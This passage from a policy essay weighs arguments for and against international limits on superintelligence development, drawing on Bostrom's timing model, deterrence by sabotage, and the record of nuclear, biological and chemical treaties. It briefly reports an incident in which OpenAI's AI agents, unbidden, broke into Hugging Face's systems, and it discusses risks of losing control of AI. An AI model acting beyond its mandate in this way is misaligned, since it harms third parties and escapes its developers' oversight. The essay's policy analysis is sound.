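The claim that existing law is enough is weaker. Prosecutors usually act after the harm and need someone to charge, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. American law also has little power over a laboratory in China. The administration has power over companies at home, as it showed when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But when officials use that power at their discretion, companies cannot know in advance what they must do, and other countries have no assurance.

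Trump's boast about the American lead also weakens his argument against slowing down. If the United States really is far ahead, it can slow down for a while without losing first place. A narrow lead would make his fear of slowing down more reasonable, but it would also be a poor guarantee of safety.

He also argued that the people now warning about AI had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces this claim to a 2018 UN report about warming beyond 1.5 degrees Celsius, which did not predict that everyone would die. The people warning about AI are also not the same people who made the climate claim. Those who asked for a slower pace in September included Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who make their money from AI.

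*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump even with China's president, Xi Jinping. When they met in Washington on 24 September, Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean without new guardrails. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though it is uncertain whether China would keep an agreement. The American position could still be right, but being outnumbered makes it harder to argue that China's refusal to talk leaves the United States no choice.

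A higher estimated risk of losing control of AI would weaken the case for staying ahead of rivals more than any other argument against limits, because nobody gains by being first to build a system that no one can control. Evidence that a rival government was preparing to misuse AI would strengthen the case for staying ahead.

### Fast models and slow institutions

A second group of critics doubts the diagnosis but does not call it a hoax. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025,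 which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so better models alone would not cure most diseases quickly. They complain that company leaders overlook such bottlenecks when promising a century of progress in a few years. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake when they treat slower progress in AI as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they oppose protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

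They propose instead a range of defences centred on resilience. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for instance by repairing software flaws quickly or keeping a hospital running when its computers fail. They call it the most neglected defence today. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make resilience more important, because no limit on a few laboratories could then keep dangerous abilities away from criminals.

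Resilience is beginning to attract funding. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This complicates Kapoor and colleagues' argument in two ways. An important sector is adopting AI quickly, and the institutional slowness that delays AI's effects elsewhere also delays the defences.

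The bottleneck argument also fits some dangers better than others. A hospital has to change its procedures before AI can improve its treatments, but an AI agent can break into a computer without anyone adopting it first. No slow institution delayed the agents in the July attack, but Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise a harder objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They point out that attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on infrastructure, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. They add that there may be only one chance to keep control of self-improving AI. Resilience depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it, so it offers little protection against a failure that kills everyone.

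Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously and propose to measure it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against imminent runaway self-improvement, but it may soon be outdated. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and if reviewers began to accept the papers, this part of the case for patience would weaken.

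Higher estimates of the risk of ordinary misuse would strengthen the case for resilience, while higher estimates of extinction risk would weaken it. Governments could also pursue both resilience and international limits, which compete mainly for money and political attention.

### What delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the dangers of AI, argues that going without superintelligence is also dangerous. Campaigners for a halt often ask why anyone should accept even a 10% chance of extinction. Bostrom replies that about 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

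His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence worked as intended, its medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

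that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The sum shows only when average life expectancy would rise, and it ignores most people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have.

The practical question is when to launch. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but people go on dying of ordinary causes. In Bostrom's timing model, the best wait in years is

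*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Suppose that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives these waits, with a second column for a superintelligence that raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years:

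| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Best wait if people could then expect 1,400 years | Best wait if they could expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years |

Much of the hurry comes from the promise of very long lives. With the more modest gain, the threshold in the simple model also falls from 97% to 33%.

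The result also depends on the model's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75% of the world's population each year, less than a third of that rate. He uses a constant 2.5% to represent an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people alive today are young enough that they are much less likely to die during a short delay than that rate implies. At a 10% risk, putting 0.75% into the formula changes the result from launching at once to waiting several years.

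The result depends most, however, on the assumption that only people already alive count. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, whereas a delay would not. Suppose a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If future generations count, and would be far more numerous than the people alive now, that reduction would far outweigh the lives lost in a single year. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best by this standard.

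In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not endorse the existing-people standard all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. The standard is not strange for policy, since governments seldom give much weight to people who may live a thousand years from now. Despite his reservation, one commenter expected others to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

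The surgery comparison leaves out consent, since a patient decides for himself but a launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom recognises that interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gave priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. This is a real challenge to comfortable people who call for a long halt, but it assumes that the poor would receive the new treatments, when they often do not receive existing ones.

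Two opponents of a halt also disagree on this point. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that clinical trials limit how fast medicine advances, a year's delay in AI would cause fewer deaths than Bostrom's model implies. Narrower AI might also provide some of the cures, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave drug discovery legal. Bostrom agrees that an early breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting longer for superintelligence.

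He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of the final step, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years. During the pause, researchers could study the system itself, and safety work should progress fastest. MIRI's treaty would stop development much earlier, on the grounds that such a system may already be too dangerous to study.

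Higher risk estimates weaken one version of the argument far more than the other. The choice between now and never hardly changes until the risk is close to 97%. In the timing model, a 50% risk makes it best to wait about nine years, even if people could then live for 1,400 years. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions could therefore still support a long pause.

### The danger in the remedy

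A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would need access to data centres around the world and some way to punish those who refused access. Bostrom fears that these powers might push the world toward totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security from the limits, as they often do, research might move into military programmes with less public oversight, where it could help someone stage a coup.

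He also warns that a temporary halt might never end. Under a strict worldwide ban, no country could continue the work and show the others the benefits. If leaders were usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group might prefer to wait a little longer.

The tools used to enforce international limits could also serve other purposes. To stop smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI chips that can report their location, shut down after crossing a forbidden border and stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. But whoever issued the permissions could also withhold them to shut down another country's computers during a trade dispute.

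Limits might also protect the leading companies. A large developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new one can. A freeze could help the leaders even more, because under MIRI's draft everyone could keep using existing models while nobody could train a better one. Lawmakers can reduce the compliance burden on small developers by exempting them from the main duties, as New York did. The effect of a freeze is harder to avoid, since any cap on new models protects existing ones from competition.

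Poorer countries have their own reasons to distrust international limits. MIRI's draft would at first deny them votes, and would normally deny them chips if they did not join. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a moratorium, would also keep chips from terrorists and "small pariah states", and the great powers would presumably decide which states those were. An agreement could offer poorer countries votes, computing power and access to safe models in return for their restraint. Without such terms, they would be accepting a permanent disadvantage to prevent a danger that others created.

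Supporters of limits can answer that an unrestrained race may concentrate power even more than limits would. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime". An inspectorate that can only forbid things is less frightening than such a regime. Governments could also divide the inspectorate's powers, let courts review its decisions and set a date on which its authority lapses. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would reveal only whether a site had complied, making inspections less useful for spying.

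Each safeguard has a drawback, though. Companies can wait out a ban that expires on a known date, and a divided council may act too slowly. The danger of abuse would also grow with time, because as training became cheaper, inspectors would have to look beyond large data centres to smaller facilities and perhaps homes. The objection is therefore stronger against a halt of several decades than against a pause of two or three years.

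A powerful enforcement body would be no less open to abuse if estimates of AI risk were higher, but people would be more willing to tolerate it and probably to give it more power.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They take the danger very seriously but expect a treaty to halt development to be "toothless" because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, such as hacking. They also argue that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on developing AI.

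Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear can restrain states in a way that a treaty cannot. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. If a state rushes to build a superintelligence, it may lose control and endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them. Rivals have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to begin.

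They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Spies learn what a rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by tampering with its data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

The first steps on the escalation ladder are cheap, and training runs fail by accident often enough that some kinds of sabotage could go unnoticed. Defending against sabotage is expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray the project.

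One clear advantage of the scheme over a treaty is that governments do not have to agree that AI might escape human control. An American president who thinks that idea is a hoax may still fear a Chinese superintelligence, and China may fear an American one. The political arm of Hendrycks's centre calls the strategy the "most implementable approach yet" (CAIS Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*), though its tie to Hendrycks means it is not a neutral judge.

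Historical precedents only partly support the idea of sabotaging a rival's AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but North Korea did. Sabotage was also less risky in those cases than it would be between the United States and China, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea are much weaker than the United States.

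Stability also requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to stop it. A project to build superintelligence is harder to identify than a missile launch, because it may look much like ordinary commercial research until late in the process and may even run in the same data centre. An accident could also be mistaken for sabotage. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the July attack. If stray American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory while both governments expected sabotage, China might retaliate before anyone had found the cause.

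*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising way to slow both sides but identifies a further weakness. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Good security against thieves and terrorists would thus weaken the peaceful part of the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending security that would stop terrorists but not a superpower.

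Their other remedies would require much of the negotiation they hoped to avoid. Governments would have to agree on formal understandings against fortified data centres, a ladder of escalation that both sides know in advance, inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday services, and perhaps joint off-switches. MIRI's draft treaty also permits sabotage and military strikes, so the two plans differ less over the use of force than over whether states should first agree on a legal limit. With such a limit, a government would at least know what it must not do if it wants to avoid being attacked.

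Higher estimates of the risk would make the threat of sabotage more credible, because a frightened government will accept more danger to stop a rival. They would also make avoiding misjudgement more important. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they think states that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept verification as a way out.

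## What nuclear, biological and chemical arms control shows

Supporters of an AI agreement often point out that rival governments have limited dangerous technologies before. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes such cooperation as "entirely achievable", and its examples include the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear and biological treaties came into force during the Cold War.

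The existence of a treaty shows only that governments were willing to sign it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% provided no oversight. Others let governments raise concerns with each other or required them to report on themselves, and only some let an independent body check the reports. A precedent helps advocates of international coordination on AI if states mostly kept the agreement and would have behaved worse without it. The second condition is usually much harder to establish.

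### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first attempt to put a new technology under international control failed, and it resembles MIRI's proposed halt more closely than any later treaty. In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch asked a new UN commission to create an international atomic authority. The authority would own or manage all atomic work that could contribute to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

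BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests why governments seriously discussed such a radical idea. The technology was extremely disruptive, people felt that international politics had reached a breaking point, and they had seen the bomb devastate two cities.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in Baruch's plan, under which the authority would survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet counterproposal put a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and arrangements for control afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Moscow also refused to give up its veto because it expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in the new authority. The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet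 Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and probably would not have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms. And the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations.

MIRI's draft treaty addresses one Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan by giving both leading governments a veto. The problem of who goes first is harder to avoid. In an AI halt, the country with the best models would keep them while inspectors entered its rival's data centres, and the rival might see this much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

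### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

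The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is often cited as an example of cooperation between enemies because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together. They gave up fairly little, though, because the treaty mainly restrained other countries. Neither superpower had to give up any warheads, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was most concerned about West Germany. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and smaller states than on limiting their own AI development, which a halt to superintelligence would require.

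The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep that promise. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and return regularly. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. If inspectors cannot account for the material, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

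In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, counting India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

The gap between the forecast and the outcome is the best-known evidence that the treaty worked, but it may overstate the treaty's effect. Kennedy was warning of what might happen "unless we are successful", and he had reason to make the danger vivid. American alliances also gave West Germany and Japan protection without bombs of their own, and American pressure ended weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The countries that most wanted the bomb stayed outside the treaty or left it. The treaty probably mattered more for undecided countries, because it gave each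 some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, and gave outsiders a legal reason to object if they were.

### Iraq and North Korea

Two members defeated the system in different ways. Iraq joined the treaty at the start and let inspectors into the sites it had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on a site that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had no routine right to look in those buildings and learned the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

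The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which countries report more of their nuclear activity, open more places to inspectors and let them collect dust and soil samples to check for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, but most countries have accepted it. If AI inspectors could enter only the data centres that a government chose to declare, the government could hide work elsewhere, as Iraq did.

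Samples taken by inspectors showed in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had plenty of evidence but no good way to act on it, because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in a war.

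Governments can also wrongly conclude that a weapons programme exists. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in the following months that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003 and found no such programme either. MIRI's draft treaty would let a member attack a suspected superintelligence project based on its own judgment of the evidence, and Iraq shows that a government can badly misjudge the evidence even with inspectors in the country.

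### American and Russian warheads

Early limits on the American and Soviet arsenals did not reduce the number of warheads. A 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads on each missile, and both countries responded by putting several warheads on a single missile. The world total kept rising, reaching about 70,000 in 1986. A cap on the computation used to train AI has a similar weakness, since developers can look for ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

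The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000. A 1987 treaty removed intermediate-range missiles, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range weapons. Both let each side inspect the other's bases. Public pressure, such as the nuclear freeze movement, may have helped start the talks, but the end of the Cold War probably explains more of the decline than the treaties do. Some of the fastest cuts came without a treaty, after George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced in the autumn of 1991 that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. Neither side could inspect the results, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

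Those parallel announcements are an encouraging precedent for AI companies or governments that want to slow down together without waiting for a treaty. But both leaders had already decided that they had too many weapons, whereas no leading AI developer thinks it has too much capability.

The last agreement in this series, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026). It had been failing for years before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

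Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for another year. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

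Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on reductions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has always refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. China could raise the same objection to an AI agreement if it thought the limits would preserve an American lead.

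The decline extends beyond one treaty. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The governments that would have to agree on AI limits therefore have little recent practice negotiating such agreements, and most of the officials who negotiated the successful ones have retired.

### A biological ban without inspectors

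Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, although they may keep small amounts of dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any investigation of itself.

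The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and violated it from the beginning. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

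Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. In fact, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had the stockpile destroyed, but without inspections he could not prove it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same suspicion to undermine a treaty on superintelligence, and this case supports their view better than any other. It also shows that a large commercial facility can hide forbidden work well, because vaccine and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. A data centre could also serve customers while training a forbidden model.

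The convention still had some effect, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and a country that wanted them would have to hide the work from its own scientists and from foreign intelligence services. But the United States gave up its biological weapons before the convention. Nixon's advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the armed forces could do without them.

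Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists quoted in *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023), describe this as a general problem. A country must allow inspections to prove that it is complying, but what inspectors see may help an enemy in a war. AI developers would have the same worry about exposing their model weights and training methods.

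There may be another attempt at verification. Segerie, who directs the French AI safety group CeSIA, points out that in September 2025 Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the biological convention. A year later Trump dismissed international control of AI itself, but he evidently does not object to every form of international verification.

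### Chemical weapons and the strongest inspectorate

The parties to the biological convention also promised in 1972 to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention came into force 25 years later, in 1997. During that time Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a chemical attack on Halabja. When the Cold War ended, the United States and Russia, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, were left with ageing stockpiles that were expensive to guard.

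The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates a large civilian industry by sorting chemicals into schedules. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no peaceful use, so a country may make only tiny amounts, for purposes such as research. Others, such as phosgene, can be used as weapons but are also used to make plastics, and companies may make them by the tonne if they declare their plants and admit inspectors. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, though none ever has. Chemical companies helped design the rules and allowed trial inspections of their factories before the treaty was finished.

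In July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* puts those stockpiles at more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States finished eleven years after its final deadline, but no treaty other than the Chemical Weapons Convention has verifiably eliminated a whole category of declared weapons held by so many states.

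The stockpiles a country declares may not include all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and chlorine again in 2018. The other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, and Russia had used its veto in 2017 to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Britain also blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent. As with North Korea, inspectors could establish the facts, but the penalties were weak.

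These violations were much smaller than the chemical warfare of the 1980s, and the major armies no longer plan to use chemical weapons. The convention is part of the reason, but those armies had also found the weapons awkward to use against troops in protective clothing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful of the older treaties for anyone drafting AI rules. It shows that states can inspect an ordinary industry without closing it down, by sorting chemicals into schedules and applying stricter rules to those that are most dangerous and least useful. Officials would have difficulty assigning an AI model to a schedule in advance, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas chemists know what sarin does before anyone makes it.

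### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

One set of arms control negotiations already concerns AI. Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons looked strong before the review conference of November 2026. In September, more than 70 states said they were willing to begin negotiations, and diplomats had already agreed on a draft text by consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). At the end of October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Løvold (2026) described two proposed timetables in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW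 committee chair proposes*. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference kept Schialer's end date but not the commitment to a treaty. On 21 November governments gave a group of experts two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single state could block it.

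The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". If the experts finish on time, they will have taken 14 years to produce a text that may not be binding.

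Slow procedure is only part of the explanation. Armies increasingly want these weapons, and an inspector examining a drone could not easily tell whether a person or a program would choose its targets. A software update could also quickly change which of them does. Many of the same difficulties would arise with frontier AI.

Wan and colleagues recommend leaving the consensus forum, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2007. Those governments agreed on their goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let civil society groups take part. The resulting convention gained 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since. Wan and colleagues still think the ban has damaged the reputation of countries that use these weapons. A treaty among willing countries suits weapons that many countries own,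 because every army that gives them up protects some civilians. It would do much less to prevent superintelligence, since the countries most likely to build it could stay out.

| Agreement | Years from first proposal to force | Means of checking | Known violations or failures | What it plausibly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed 1946, never adopted | International ownership or management of dangerous plants | The Soviet Union refused the terms | Nothing directly |
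| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 to 1970 | IAEA inspectors | Iraq's secret programme; North Korea's bomb | Fewer nuclear-armed states |
| New START | 2009 to 2011, expired 2026 | Mutual inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Russia suspended participation in 2023 | A predictable ceiling for about a decade |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 to 1975 | None | The Soviet programme | No government openly claims the weapons |
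| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 to 1997 | OPCW inspectors | Syrian attacks; the Salisbury poisoning | Destruction of declared stockpiles |
| Autonomous weapons | Talks since 2014, no agreement | Undecided | No rules yet to break | Little so far |

### What the historical record leaves out

These cases are not a fair sample, and they are biased in more than one direction. Successful restraint leaves little evidence. If a government considered a nuclear programme in 1965 and dropped the idea because a treaty was coming, the only record may be a few memoranda, while histories of the subject usually cover North Korea's bomb. Judging arms control by its famous cases may therefore make it look less effective than it is.

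Governments also prefer treaties that ban things they do not want. Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention never had chemical weapons, so their perfect compliance is little evidence of the treaty's strength. Undetected cheating also looks like compliance. In 1985 a careful scholar could have called the Biological Weapons Convention a moderate success, although its largest violator's weapons programme was then near its height. Historians may still be making similar errors.

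Lists of treaties are also misleading because they omit agreements governments failed to reach. A database like the one Wan and colleagues used includes New START but not the Baruch Plan. Someone estimating the chances of an AI treaty would need to count both, and nobody knows how many other proposals were abandoned before they reached a conference.

Any list of the conditions for success is therefore tentative. There are too few treaties to show which conditions mattered most, particularly as several tended to occur together.

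### How AI compares on the conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether they can carry it out. How much states want it depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. Five narrower conditions recur in the cases above, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

The nuclear bargain was possible because only a handful of countries could enrich uranium in the 1960s. Frontier AI is currently similar, because training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues base their plan partly on this fact and warn that delay makes the bottleneck more likely to ease. Nuclear technology did eventually spread, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Of the three, only North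 Korea has tested a bomb, so the spread of a technology does not necessarily end restraint. But building a bomb still takes years and a state's resources, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model.

States have also found it easier to ban what they could detect. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which foreign instruments could detect. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on enough inspections to catch hidden ones. The SALT agreement likewise limited missile launchers because each side could count them by satellite. AI development is only partly detectable. Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) pays particular attention to AI development that relies on thousands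 of chips. But satellites cannot show what those chips are computing, and once training is over, the model is a file, which is easier to hide than a flask of anthrax and costs almost nothing to copy.

AI is harder to control than missiles or nerve gas because it has many civilian uses, while only armed forces needed those weapons. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, says a complete ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology has countless other uses, but that restricting particular uses may be possible. Peczeli (2024) agrees that arms control should limit the most destabilising applications of new technologies rather than try to stop their development. Restricting applications is sensible for weapons that people aim at each other, but it does not help with loss of control, where the danger may come from a model intended for peaceful work.

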